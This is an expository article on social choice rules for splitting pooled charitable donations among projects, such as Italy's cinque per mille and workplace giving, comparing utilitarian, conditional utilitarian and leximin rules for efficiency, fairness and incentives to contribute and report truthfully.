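# Rules for spending pooled donations on public projects: efficiency, fairness and the incentive to contribute

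## Pooled money and the tests a spending rule must pass

In social choice theory, a distribution rule is a procedure for dividing a common pool of money among public projects, given which projects each contributor cares about. The projects are public in the economist's sense because a donor who cares about a food bank benefits from every euro it receives, whoever gave it, so donors can gain by pooling their money.

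Suppose two donors have 1 unit of money each. One approves of projects a and b, the other of b and c. If they give separately, the first might fund a and the second c, so each sees 1 unit go to a project she approves of. If both fund b, each sees 2 units go to such a project, without giving more or paying for anything she dislikes. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) gives this example with Amazon customers as the donors. At the time, each customer could pick one of more than a million charities to receive 0.5% of the price of a purchase.

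Two donors can agree directly on how to spend their pooled money, but when there are thousands of donors with overlapping lists of projects, somebody has to choose a formula. The formula could put everything into the most popular project, favour whichever donor fares worst, let the donors choose in turn, or maximise the product of their utilities (the Nash product rule, named after the mathematician John Nash). Some formulas waste possible gains, some fund nothing that donors with unusual tastes want, and some give donors a reason to keep their money or lie about their preferences, and no formula avoids all of these faults.

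### Where donors already pool money

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) opens with the Italian *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand"), which lets a taxpayer redirect 0.5% of her income tax to an organisation of her choice. She writes the organisation's tax code on her return and signs, and the state gives up that revenue. On the 2025 returns 18,460,316 people signed, and 15,744,457 of them named a beneficiary, according to Il Post's *A chi sono andati i soldi del 5 per mille* (2026). The organisations will receive over €602 million, the most since the scheme began in 2006.

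The money is divided very unevenly. Padovanews' *5 per mille 2025* (2026) reports the revenue agency's count of 96,540 eligible bodies. Of these, 72,879 charities and other non-profits share a little over €378 million, an average of about €5,200 each, while 107 health bodies share €101 million, an average of more than €940,000 each.

Each taxpayer can name only one organisation, though she would presumably be glad to support any of several. Brandl and colleagues argue that if the form had room for a list, the state could probably divide the money so that every participant saw more of it go to organisations on her list. This is a conjecture, and the Italian figures cannot show how large the gain would be because the form collects no second choices. The government also caps total payouts, and this year it raised the cap from €525 million to €610 million. Padovanews reports that the higher sum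 is already fully assigned and very probably falls short of what the signatures called for. A signature may therefore bring an organisation less than the full 0.5%, which the theory does not account for.

Workplace giving has the same structure. In a talk on *Funding Public Projects* (2021), Brandl, Brandt and colleagues cite Microsoft, whose employees raised $208 million for 27,000 nonprofits and schools in 2021, and Apple, whose giving programme had sent nearly $725 million to 39,000 organisations since 2011. The employees choose independently, so two colleagues may never find out that they like the same wildlife charity. Another candidate is the donor-advised fund, an account in which a donor sets money aside for charity with an asset manager and later recommends grants. One such manager, Fidelity Charitable, paid out over $9 billion to 170,000 organisations in 2020. On a smaller scale,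 residents of an apartment block might share the cost of a courtyard garden, or student clubs might fund events together. Large foundations have an interest too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which was then granting more than $100 million a year, asked academics for ways to combine its staff's differing views about where to give.

### The model

A set N of n donors faces a finite set of projects. Donor i has a budget Bᵢ and contributes Cᵢ ≤ Bᵢ to a pool, whose total is |C| = C₁ + … + Cₙ. A distribution δ assigns an amount δ(x) ≥ 0 to each project x, and these amounts must add up to |C|, so no money stays unspent. A rule f turns the contributions and preferences into a distribution. The model assumes that every project can absorb any amount, which fits a food bank reasonably well but not a bridge that costs three million and can't be partly funded.

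In the simplest version each donor hands in a list Aᵢ of the projects she approves and is indifferent among them. Her utility is then the total spent on her list:

uᵢ(δ) = Σ δ(x), summed over the projects x in Aᵢ.

If the rule spends 6 units on a, 3 on b and 1 on c, a donor who approves b and c has utility 4. She does not care how those 4 units are divided between b and c, or who paid them. Such approval preferences are crude, but donors only have to name the projects they approve, and most of the sharpest results concern preferences of this kind.

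The general version has linear utilities. Donor i attaches a value uᵢ(x) ≥ 0 to each unit of money spent on project x, and the values add up:

uᵢ(δ) = Σ uᵢ(x)·δ(x), summed over all projects x.

The hundredth unit is worth as much to her as the first, and spending on one project never makes another more or less valuable. A project is acceptable to her if uᵢ(x) is above zero. Since utility has no natural unit, Brandl and colleagues divide each donor's values by her smallest positive one, so that her least-liked acceptable project is worth exactly 1. Someone who rates a park at 4, a museum at 12 and a stadium at 0 ends up with 1, 3 and 0. The scaling has a practical meaning, because the same unit also serves as the value of money the donor keeps out of the pool. In effect, she could always spend it herself on something she finds merely acceptable. (If her own spending could do better than that,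 some verdicts on the rules change.)

Economists who study voluntary giving have mostly worried about how much people give. In the analysis of public goods that runs from Paul Samuelson in 1954 to Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in 1986, each person decides alone how much to pay. She bears the full cost of her gift but enjoys only her own part of the benefit, so in equilibrium people give too little. Brandl and colleagues largely set this problem aside and focus on the waste that arises in dividing the money among good causes. They have in mind donors whose gifts are more or less fixed in size, such as an employee whose company matches her gift, a taxpayer whose alternative is to leave the money with the state, or someone who has already set aside part of her income for charity. Even these donors can hold back part of their budgets, though, and a badly chosen rule can give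 them a reason to.

### Whose money it is

Much of the mathematics comes from a related problem in which the budget is fixed and the voters did not contribute to it. In participatory budgeting, for example, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) studies this version. Each of n voters has a claim to 1/n of the budget, and the rule returns percentages. These percentages can also represent the chances in a lottery or the share of seminars to hold on each weekday. When every donor gives the same amount, results about efficiency and fairness are the same for fixed budgets and pooled donations.

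Results about participation in votes on city spending do not carry over to pooled donations, because a donor who stays away keeps her money. A resident who stays away from the vote saves nothing, since the city spends the money anyway, so voting is worthwhile for her if her ballot shifts the division of the money even slightly toward what she wants.

Suppose nine donors have given 1 unit each, and 3 of those 9 units go to projects that a tenth donor approves of. She then adds 1 unit. Strict participation, a condition suited to fixed budgets, requires only that her projects' share of the pool rise above one third, which means more than 3⅓ of the 10 units. But her 1 unit may then add little more than a third of a unit to her projects, and she would have done better to give it directly to one of them. Her contribution is worth making only if her projects receive at least 4 units.

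### Tests of waste and fairness

A distribution δ is *efficient* if no other distribution of the same pool is better for at least one donor and worse for none. In symbols, there is no δ′ with uᵢ(δ′) ≥ uᵢ(δ) for every donor i and uᵢ(δ′) > uᵢ(δ) for at least one. In the opening example with two donors, spending 1 unit on a and 1 on c is inefficient because spending 2 units on b is better for both. Splitting each donor's unit evenly over her list is also inefficient. Project b then gets 1 unit and the other two get half a unit each, which gives both donors utility 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get if everything went to b. The comparison counts only donors, so a change that helps all of them is an improvement even if it hurts someone who gave nothing.

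Efficiency does not guarantee fairness. If one donor approves only a and another only b, spending both their units on a is efficient, since any change would leave the first donor worse off. *Positive share* rules out this outcome by requiring uᵢ(δ) > 0 for every donor who contributed. This requirement is very weak. If ninety-nine donors approve only a and one approves only b, spending one cent on b and the rest on a satisfies it.

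A more serious guarantee is that nobody's money goes to projects she does not care about. A distribution is *decomposable* if it can be written as a sum of personal distributions, δ = δ₁ + … + δₙ, where δᵢ spends exactly Cᵢ and δᵢ(x) > 0 only if uᵢ(x) > 0. In the opening example, spending 2 units on b passes because each donor can regard her own unit as having gone to b, but spending 2 units on a fails because the second donor's unit would go to a project she does not value. The property is indispensable when no central office holds the money and the rule only recommends where each donor should send her own, since a donor will probably ignore a recommendation to fund something worthless to her.

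To check decomposability from the definition, one has to find the personal distributions. Brandl and colleagues prove that an equivalent condition avoids the search. For every group G of donors,

Σ δ(x), over the projects x that someone in G approves, ≥ Σ Cᵢ, over the donors i in G.

In words, the projects that at least one member of the group approves must together receive at least what the group gave. A decomposable distribution meets this condition because all of the group's money goes to those projects. Proving the converse takes a duality argument from linear programming, based on the same idea as Hall's marriage theorem in combinatorics. If donors' money cannot be matched to projects they approve, then there is some group whose approved projects together received less than the group gave.

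Covering groups as well as individuals makes the inequality stricter. Suppose three donors give 1 each, two of them approve only a, the third approves only b, and the rule spends 1 unit on a and 2 on b. For each donor alone, at least 1 unit goes to a project she approves. But the first two gave 2 units between them and a received only 1, so one of their units went to b, which neither approves. With approval preferences, the group inequality is the fairness condition known as group fair share. Its version for single donors, uᵢ(δ) ≥ Cᵢ, is individual fair share, which is weaker but still far stronger than positive share.

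With linear utilities, decomposability is still a coarse test because it only separates acceptable projects from worthless ones. If a donor values a museum at 3 and a park at 1, a distribution can be decomposable even when her whole contribution goes to the park.

### Whether to give and whether to tell the truth

A donor can act strategically in choosing how much to contribute and what to say about her preferences.

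*Contribution incentive-compatibility* concerns the amount. A rule has the property if an extra ε from any donor raises her utility by at least ε:

uᵢ(f(C₋ᵢ, Cᵢ)) − uᵢ(f(C₋ᵢ, Cᵢ − ε)) ≥ ε for every ε between 0 and Cᵢ,

where C₋ᵢ stands for what the others give. Put differently, utility minus contribution never falls as the contribution rises, so giving her whole budget is at least as good for her as giving any smaller amount, whatever the others do. If the second donor in the opening example has already put 1 unit on b, and the first joins and b rises to 2, the first donor's utility goes from 1 to 2 and her unit has paid for itself.

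Efficiency and decomposability together do not guarantee this. Brandl and colleagues show it with five donors and three projects, here called p, q and r. Christian gives 2 and approves only p. Dominik gives 2 and approves p and q. Felix and Florian give 1 each and approve only q, and Warut gives 1 and approves only r. Suppose the rule spends 3 on p, 3 on q and 1 on r, splitting Dominik's money between p and q. Felix then has utility 3. Suppose also that if Felix withdraws his unit, the rule moves all of Dominik's money to q, so that it spends 2 on p, 3 on q and 1 on r. Felix still has utility 3, and he keeps his unit. Both distributions are efficient and decomposable, but Felix's gift does not raise his utility because it only frees some of Dominik's money for p.

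The reverse can also happen. In an example from *Funding Public Projects*, one donor approves a and b, a second approves a and c, and a third approves only d. Each gives 1, and the rule spends 1 unit on a and 2 on d. If either of the first two had stayed out, the rule would have spent nothing on her projects, so her unit raises her utility by exactly 1 and she has no reason to withhold it. But together the two gave 2 units and their projects received only 1, which violates the group inequality. This is possible because contribution incentives depend on what changes when a donor adds money, while decomposability depends on where all the money ends up.

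*Strategyproofness* concerns what donors report. No donor may gain by handing in a false list A′ᵢ in place of her true list Aᵢ:

uᵢ(f(A₁, …, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(A₁, …, A′ᵢ, …, Aₙ)),

where uᵢ is her true utility on both sides. The typical temptation is to hide a popular favourite. A donor who likes both a well-funded hospital and an obscure theatre may leave the hospital off her list, trusting others to pay for it, so that the rule steers more money to the theatre. With linear utilities the condition is the same, except that the donor misstates her values instead of her list.

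Neither incentive property implies the other. A rule that ignores the lists and splits the pool equally over four projects is strategyproof because reports have no effect. But under the same rule, a donor who approves only one of the four projects gains a quarter of a unit of utility for each unit she gives, so she does better to keep her money. According to a 2023 comparison by Brandl and colleagues, donors always do well to contribute under the Nash product rule but can sometimes gain by misreporting. Research papers tend to study one decision at a time. *Funding Public Projects* takes preferences as known and lets the contributions vary, while Brandt and colleagues fix the contributions and let the reports vary. Calling a rule "incentive-compatible" is therefore not very informative without specifying whether the incentive is to contribute or to report truthfully.

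### Five donors and four projects

A small example that Brandt and colleagues used in 2021 is enough to distinguish the main rules. Five donors give 1 unit each, for a pool of 5, to be spent on four projects, W, X, Y and Z. An entry of 1 means that the donor approves of the project.

| Donor | Contribution | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
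| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Donors 1 to 4 each approve one project from the pair W and X and one from the pair Y and Z, with each donor approving a different combination. Without donor 5, the two pairs would be interchangeable, because spending 2 units on each of W and X would give all four donors utility 2, and so would spending 2 units on each of Y and Z. Donor 5 breaks this tie by approving only W.

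Because of that pattern, any distribution that gives money to both Y and Z is inefficient. If half a unit moves from Y to W and another half from Z to X, each of donors 1 to 4 loses half a unit on one approved project and gains it back on the other, while donor 5 is half a unit better off. An efficient distribution must therefore give nothing to at least one of Y and Z, even though two donors approve each of them.

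The group inequality narrows the range further. W must receive at least 1 unit, because donor 5 gave 1 and approves nothing else. It can receive at most 3, because donors 3 and 4 together gave 2 units and neither approves W. Similar reasoning limits each of the other projects to 2. Many distributions are still possible. For example, spending 2 units on W, 1 on X and 2 on Y is efficient and decomposable, and it gives donor 1 a utility of 4 and donor 4 a utility of 1, although they contributed the same amount.

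## The utilitarian rule and its conditional version

Many ways of spending the five donors' money satisfy both efficiency and the group inequality, so a rule needs a further principle to pick one. The utilitarian rule picks the distribution with the largest total utility for the donors.

With approval preferences, this only takes counting. A unit of money spent on project x raises the utility of every donor who approves x by 1. If s(x) is the number of donors who approve x, the total utility of a distribution δ is

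Σ uᵢ(δ), summed over the donors = Σ s(x)·δ(x), summed over the projects.

Each unit adds most to total utility when it goes to the project with the highest s(x), so the rule spends the whole pool there. If several projects tie for first, it splits the pool evenly among them. In the five-donor example, three donors approve W and two approve each of the other projects, so W receives all 5 units. Donors 1, 2 and 5 then have utility 5, donors 3 and 4 have utility 0, and the total is 15.

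In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) describe the rule as approval voting adapted to a divisible budget. They count tied projects as one if the projects have exactly the same supporters, so a charity that registers under two names does not get a double share of the tie.

The rule is efficient. If some other distribution were better for one donor and worse for none, its total utility would be larger, and the rule would have chosen it. This argument also works when donors value projects at numbers other than 0 and 1.

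With approval preferences the rule is also strategyproof, for the same reason that approval voting is. A donor can't gain by leaving off a project she likes, which lowers its count, or by adding one she doesn't like, which raises its count. This holds even when projects tie. Suppose three projects tie and she approves two of them, so two thirds of the pool goes to projects she likes. If she drops one of the two, it falls out of the tie, and only half the pool goes to a project she likes.

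### Donors who pay for other people's projects

Donors 3 and 4 gave 2 of the 5 units, and both of those units went to W, which neither donor approves. The outcome therefore fails even positive share, the weakest of the fairness requirements. The same happens when the count is close. If 51 donors approve only a and 49 approve only b, the rule spends everything on a.

Donor 3 would do better to keep her money. If she stays out, the pool is 4 units, and W receives all of it because it still has three supporters, while Z has two and X and Y have one each. Her utility is 0 whether or not she gives, but contribution incentive-compatibility requires her unit to raise it by at least 1. Donor 4 is in the same position. If the two of them left the pool and spent their 2 units on X, which both approve, each would have utility 2.

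A larger gift would not help donor 3, because the sum counts every donor once, however much she gives. If she gave 100 units, the rule would spend 104 on W. If the rule instead weighted each donor's approvals by the size of her gift, a big enough gift would make X win. But a donor whose gift is too small to change the winner would still get nothing for it.

A decisive donor, on the other hand, gains far more than she contributes. Without donor 5, each project has two supporters, so the rule spends 1 unit on each and donors 1 to 4 all have utility 2. When donor 5 adds 1 unit and a ballot for W, the rule spends the whole pool on W. Her utility rises from 1 to 5, while donors 3 and 4 drop from 2 to 0.

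The rule looks less bad in a vote on a fixed city budget, where voting costs people no money. Brandt and colleagues say it satisfies a weak form of participation in that setting, meaning that a voter never does worse by voting.

### Why Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do not help

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is economists' standard scheme for getting honest answers in collective decisions. It chooses the outcome with the largest total of reported utilities and charges each participant for the loss her report causes everyone else. If people can trade utility against money at a fixed rate, these charges make reporting truthfully each participant's best strategy. Brandl and colleagues consider the mechanism for pooled donations and reject it.

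It spends the money exactly as the utilitarian rule does, so it has the same effect on a donor's willingness to give. In the five-donor example, with the pool of 5 already collected, the charges are all zero. Without donor 5's ballot, the other four could reach a total utility of at most 10, because no project would have more than two supporters. Spending everything on W already gives those four donors 10 in total, so donor 5 causes them no loss and owes nothing. The same calculation gives zero for each of the others, including donor 3, who has given 1 unit and still has utility 0.

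The mechanism also fails to balance its budget. Suppose its charges have to cover the spending, and the decision is whether to spend 1 unit on W. Donors 1, 2 and 5 each value that at 1, so the total benefit is 3 against a cost of 1, and the mechanism goes ahead. Any two of these donors would have been enough to justify the expense, so no single donor's report changes the decision and nobody owes a charge. The unit therefore has to come from outside the mechanism. According to Brandl and colleagues, the mechanism generally runs a deficit of this kind.

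### The conditional utilitarian rule

A better repair keeps the utilitarian aim but restricts where each donor's money may go. The conditional utilitarian rule chooses the decomposable distribution with the largest total utility. Duddy (2015) introduced the rule in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* ("dichotomous" means approval preferences) and noted that it is strategyproof. Aziz and colleagues later worked out its fairness and efficiency.

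A simple count is again enough to compute the rule. In a decomposable distribution, every unit of money comes from a donor and goes to a project she approves. A unit spent on x adds s(x) to total utility. Each donor's contribution can be allocated independently of the others, so total utility is largest when each contribution goes to the projects with the highest s(x) among those its donor approves. If several of these projects tie, the rule splits the contribution evenly among them.

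In the five-donor example, W is the most popular project on the lists of donors 1, 2 and 5, so all their money goes there. Donor 3 approves X and Y, which have two supporters each, so half her unit goes to each. Donor 4's unit splits in the same way between X and Z.

| Donor | To W | To X | To Y | To Z | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
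| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 |

Total utility is 13, down from 15 under the utilitarian rule. Any rule that gives each donor a utility at least as large as her own gift would lose at least one of these two units, because the best such distribution spends 4 on W and 1 on X, for a total of 14. Decomposability lowers the total by one more because it limits W to 3.

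The total of 13 is the highest that any decomposable distribution can reach, but this does not show that the rule always produces the most utility a fair rule can. *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination* (Greger, 2024) shows that the conditional utilitarian rule does not always maximise total utility within a certain class of rules, a result Greger calls surprising.

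Aziz and colleagues see the rule as a variant of random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one voter and her favourite outcome wins. Here each donor is a dictator over her own contribution. Since she is indifferent among the projects she approves, the other donors' approvals can determine which of them receives her money without making her worse off.

If a donor approves every project, she has no preferences for the rule to protect, so all her money goes to the most popular project. If a sixth donor of this kind added 1 unit to the example, W would rise from 3 to 4 and the other projects would receive the same amounts as before. An employer with no favourites of its own could match its staff's gifts in this way, but all its money would go to the project that is already most popular.

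The rule is also easy to run. A website can collect the ballots and publish the number of approvals for each project, which is all the information donors need. Each donor can then send her money directly to the most popular projects on her own list.

### Why donors do well to give

The rule satisfies decomposability because it sends a donor's money only to projects she approves. For the incentive to contribute, suppose a donor who already gives adds ε. The rule sends the extra money to projects she approves. The approval counts don't change, so nobody else's money moves, and her utility rises by exactly ε.

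Now suppose she was giving nothing and joins the pool. Her ballot adds one approval to every project on her list. Suppose another donor, j, has been splitting her money evenly over the most popular projects on her own list. If the newcomer approves any of these, they become more popular than the rest, and all of j's money goes to them. If she approves none of them, another project that both donors like may tie with them and take a share of j's money. Otherwise j's money stays where it is. The newcomer's projects therefore never lose money from other donors, and they also gain her own contribution.

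Donor 3's decision illustrates this. If she stays out, W has three supporters, Z has two, and X and Y have one each. Donor 4 gives her whole unit to Z, so the rule spends 3 on W and 1 on Z, and donor 3 has utility 0. If she joins, X ties with Z for the most supporters among the projects donor 4 supports, so donor 4 gives half her unit to X. Donor 3's utility rises to 1.5, of which 1 comes from her own money and 0.5 from donor 4's. Under the utilitarian rule, the same gift would not have changed her utility.

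Aziz and colleagues use much the same reasoning to show that the rule also meets strict participation, the weaker condition for fixed budgets.

Donors with the same tastes also increase each other's influence. Suppose a sixth donor joins with 1 unit and the same list as donor 3, {X, Y}. W, X and Y then have three supporters each. Donor 4's money moves entirely to X, and donor 1, who approves W and Y, sends half of hers to Y. The rule spends 2.5 on W, 2 on X and 1.5 on Y. The sixth donor's 1 unit therefore raises donor 3's utility by 2, from 1.5 to 3.5.

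The rule counts supporters, so a donor of one cent affects a project's popularity as much as a donor of a thousand euros. A person could exploit this by splitting her gift among several accounts and voting from each. Measuring a project's popularity by the total given by its supporters would remove this incentive. The argument about contributions would still hold, since a larger gift would raise the totals of all the donor's projects equally and could only move other people's money towards them.

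### Why lying does not pay

A donor might try to exploit the others by hiding her approval of a popular project. In the five-donor example, donor 1 approves W and Y, and donors 2 and 5 will fund W anyway. Donor 1 could report only Y, so that her unit goes to Y.

The trick fails. Without her approval, W has only two supporters, so all four projects are tied. Her own unit goes to Y, donor 5's still goes to W, and donors 2, 3 and 4 each split theirs evenly between the two projects they approve. The rule spends 1.5 on W, 1 on X, 1.5 on Y and 1 on Z. Her true utility, which is the total spent on W and Y, falls from 3.5 to 3 because half of donor 2's unit now goes to Z, a project she doesn't value, instead of W.

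Aziz and colleagues prove the general case by examining how a lie affects the spending of each donor's money. Under an honest ballot, all of the liar's own contribution already goes to projects she approves, and she values them equally, so lying cannot improve how it is spent. She could gain only through a change in how other donors' money is spent.

Suppose the liar leaves some projects she likes off her ballot, and let j be another donor. If j is funding none of the dropped projects, j's money does not move. If j is funding only dropped projects, all of j's money is already going to projects the liar likes, so moving it cannot benefit her. If j is funding some dropped projects and some others, the dropped ones fall out of the tie and j's money moves to the others. The share of j's money going to projects the liar likes can then fall but not rise.

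She could also add projects that she doesn't like. This raises their counts, so other donors' money can only move towards them, and some of her own may too. If she drops some projects and adds others, the lie amounts to two successive changes, neither of which helps her.

An extra approval never reduces what a project receives under either the utilitarian rule or its conditional version, so a charity can safely encourage more people to approve it. Brandt and colleagues call this property monotonicity and note that it follows from strategyproofness.

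### What the conditional rule wastes

The conditional utilitarian rule is not efficient. In the five-donor example, it funds both Y and Z, which no efficient distribution does. Moving Y's money to W and Z's to X gives W 3.5 and X 1.5, which raises donor 5's utility from 3 to 3.5 without lowering anyone else's.

The rule cannot make this change, because donors 3 and 4 gave 2 units and the projects they approve would receive only 1.5. The other half unit of their money would go to W. They would lose no utility, so a central office that has already collected all 5 units could make the change without harming any donor. But if the donors send the money themselves, donors 3 and 4 have no reason to send half a unit to W.

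The conflict in this example is general. The rule picks the decomposable distribution with the highest total utility. Any distribution that was better for one donor and worse for none would have a higher total, so it cannot be decomposable. Brandt and colleagues call this property decomposable efficiency. Any change that helps someone and hurts nobody must therefore spend part of some donor's money on projects she does not approve.

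Decomposability alone does not make a rule wasteful, though. If donors 3 and 4 both gave their whole unit to X, W would get 3 and X would get 2, which is decomposable and efficient. The total utility would also be 13, so this distribution is just as good by the rule's own standard. Donors 1 and 2 would each lose half a unit of utility, and donors 3 and 4 would each gain half a unit.

The even split over tied projects causes the loss in this case. Ranking the projects in advance and giving everything to the highest-ranked one in a tie prevents the loss if X ranks above Y and Z. If Y and Z rank above X, it makes the loss worse, because donor 3's unit goes to Y and donor 4's to Z. The outcome is then W 3, Y 1 and Z 1, but spending 4 on W and 1 on X would raise donor 5's utility by a whole unit without lowering anyone else's. No fixed ranking can avoid waste for every set of ballots, since a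 theorem by Brandt and colleagues implies that a strategyproof rule that gives every donor something must sometimes be inefficient.

The conditional utilitarian rule never funds a project if all its supporters also approve another project with more supporters, because each of them would fund the more popular one. Duddy proved that with at most three projects, or at most four donors, every way of dividing money among the remaining projects is efficient. The smallest case in which the rule can be inefficient therefore has five donors and four projects, as in the running example.

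Aziz and colleagues show that larger groups also avoid waste if the projects can be arranged in a line so that every donor's list is an unbroken stretch of it. Residents of a long street who each approve the playgrounds near their own house would satisfy this condition. Donors to international charities probably would not, since someone may care about malaria and animal shelters but nothing that falls between them in any sensible order. For such groups the loss can be serious, although Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, list a worst case that grows no faster than the cube root of the number of donors.

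### When donors like some projects more than others

Both rules extend to linear utilities. The count s(x) becomes the sum of the donors' values for a unit spent on x, and the rest of each rule stays the same. However, the proofs of strategyproofness no longer work.

How strongly donors value a project can now outweigh how many of them value it. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, two donors give 1 unit each. One values project a at 1 and project b at 0, and the other values a at 1 and b at 3. Both find project a acceptable, but each unit spent on b adds 3 to total utility, while each unit spent on a adds only 2. The utilitarian rule therefore spends both units on b, and the donor who cares only about a gets nothing for her money. The conditional rule spends 1 unit on each project because it may not spend her contribution on b.

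Donors have a reason to exaggerate their valuations if higher reports bring more money to the projects they like. In the five-donor example, donor 3 truly values X and Y at 1 each. If she instead reports that X is worth 4 to her, X's score becomes 5 (her 4 plus donor 4's 1), against 3 for W. The utilitarian rule then moves the entire pool to X, and her true utility rises from 0 to 5.

Scaling each donor's smallest positive value to 1 does not stop this, because the smallest positive value in her report, for Y, is already 1. Donor 5 could retaliate by claiming to value W at 10 and X at 1, which would win the pool back for W. Once both donors misreport, the reported numbers show little about what anybody wants.

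Exaggeration is less of a danger under the conditional rule, since no report can send another donor's money to a project that donor has called unacceptable. But donors have a different reason to lie. Suppose four donors give 1 unit each. Three of them approve only b, and the fourth values a at 3 and b at 1. If the fourth donor tells the truth, a scores 3 and b scores 4. Both projects are acceptable to her, so the rule sends her unit to b, which has the higher score. All 4 units go to b, and her utility is 4.

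If she claims that b is worthless to her, the rule has to spend her unit on a, while the other three donors still fund b. Her true utility is then 6, with 3 from the unit spent on a and 3 from the three units spent on b. The lie raises her utility by half, but each of the other donors loses a unit of utility because b receives 3 units instead of 4.

With approval preferences, she would have gained nothing from this lie, because she would not have minded which of her acceptable projects received her money. Here she minds a great deal, and the rule gives her preference between them no more weight than anyone else's. A simpler ballot would not solve the problem. If she could only tick projects, ticking both would give her utility 4, while ticking a alone would give her 6. Truthfulness is therefore guaranteed only if donors really are indifferent among the projects they approve, and using a tick-box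 form does not make them indifferent.

The incentive to contribute is more robust. When a donor joins the pool, her values enter the scores, and another donor's money moves from project x to project y only if the newcomer values y at least as much as x. Her own money goes to a project she finds acceptable, which is worth at least 1 per unit to her. In the last example, the fourth donor would have utility 3 if she stayed out and kept her unit, and she has utility 4 if she joins honestly, a gain just large enough to make up for the unit she gives up. But if she can give directly to project a, she does better by staying out, because her unit is then worth 3 to her and her utility is 6.

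## The leximin rule: protecting the worst-off donor

Both utilitarian rules add up the donors' utilities, so a large gain for some donors can outweigh a loss for someone who already has less. The leximin rule instead chooses the distribution whose lowest utility is as high as possible. If several distributions tie, it compares their second-lowest utilities, then their third-lowest, and so on. For example, it prefers utilities of 2, 2 and 2 to utilities of 1, 6 and 6, although the second total is more than twice as large. Aziz and colleagues call the leximin rule the egalitarian rule.

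In the five-donor example, the rule spends 2.5 units on W and 2.5 on X, which gives every donor utility 2.5. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, donors 3 and 4 had only 1.5 each. Total utility falls from 13 to 12.5.

No distribution gives the worst-off donor more than 2.5. Donor 3 approves X and Y, and donor 5 approves only W, so no unit of money can benefit both of them. Their utilities add up to at most 5, so at least one of them gets 2.5 or less. To give both exactly 2.5, the rule must spend 2.5 on W and nothing on Z. The same argument for donors 4 and 5 rules out spending on Y, so the other 2.5 goes to X.

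### Computing the distribution

Since each donor's utility is a sum, a computer can find the lowest utility by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The first program is:

maximise t, subject to uᵢ(δ) ≥ t for every donor i, δ(x) ≥ 0 for every project x, and Σ δ(x) = |C|.

Its answer, t*, is the lowest utility in the leximin distribution, but one solution may not show which donors must stay at that level. Suppose donor 5 approved both W and X. Spending 1.25 on each of the four projects would then give all five donors a utility of 2.5, which is still the highest possible minimum. But spending 2.5 on each of W and X would raise donor 5's utility to 5 and leave the others at 2.5.

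The algorithm in *Truthful Cake Sharing* (Bei, Lu and Suksompong, 2021) therefore tests the donors one at a time. For each donor, a second program computes how far her utility can rise above t* while everyone else keeps at least t*. If it can't rise at all, the algorithm fixes it at t*. This must happen for at least one donor. Otherwise, for each donor there would be a distribution that puts her above t* and keeps everyone else at t* or higher, and the average of these distributions would put everyone above t*. The algorithm then maximises the lowest utility among the remaining donors and repeats these steps until it has fixed everyone's utility. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of donors.

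Sometimes several distributions are optimal, but each donor has the same utility in all of them. If two optimal distributions gave some donor different utilities, their average would be better than either, because it would raise the lowest of the utilities that differ. The amount each project receives may still differ between optimal distributions, as in the tie between the pairs W, X and Y, Z when donor 5 stays out.

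### What the rule guarantees

The rule is efficient, because a change that helped one donor and harmed nobody would also improve the ordered list of utilities.

The leximin rule also guarantees each of n donors that at least 1/n of the pool goes to projects they approve. Aziz and colleagues prove this by picking one approved project for each donor and spending 1/n of the pool on each pick. Every donor then has a utility of at least |C|/n, and the lowest utility under leximin can't be smaller than that. If all donors give the same amount, |C|/n is what each of them gave, so the rule satisfies individual fair share. The guarantee is stronger when every donor approves at least one of a few projects. In the five-donor example, every donor approves W or X, so each is guaranteed half the pool.

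The rule does not protect groups in this way. Donors 1, 2 and 5 together gave 3 units, but the projects that at least one of them approves (W, Y and Z) receive only 2.5. The other half unit goes to X, which none of the three approves, so the distribution is not decomposable. The gap can be much larger. If 99 donors approve only a, one approves only b, and each gives 1 unit, the rule spends 50 units on each project. 49 of the 99 donors' units therefore go to a project that none of them approves.

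One could apply leximin only to decomposable distributions, much as the conditional utilitarian rule maximizes total utility only among them. Brandl and colleagues found that this version discourages giving, because it uses new money to help donors with low utility, who may not share the contributor's interests. Suppose three donors give 1 unit each and approve {a}, {b} and {a,b}. The rule splits the third donor's unit evenly, so each project gets 1.5. If a fourth donor who approves only a adds 1 unit, the rule moves all of the third donor's money to b. Project a then rises only to 2, so the fourth donor gains half a unit of utility from giving 1 unit.

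### Where equal protection makes sense

The moral case for leximin goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society permits inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. In a common pool, the idea is that a donor whose projects get almost nothing has a stronger complaint than one whose projects lose part of a large share.

Aziz and colleagues think the rule suits a club that must offer its members important training. Suppose the club can pay an instructor for ten hours. Nine members are free only in the evening and the tenth only in the morning. Under the leximin rule, the club schedules five hours at each time. If a member needs five hours to qualify, only this timetable lets everyone qualify. Dividing the hours in proportion to numbers would leave the tenth member with one hour. The money also belongs to the club, so no member can complain that her gift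 paid for somebody else's session.

The argument for protecting the worst-off is weaker for donations to charity. Rawls compared people's prospects over a whole life, but a donor's utility in this model is only the money that reaches projects she likes. A millionaire whose favourite charity is unpopular could count as the worst-off donor.

### Why numbers do not count

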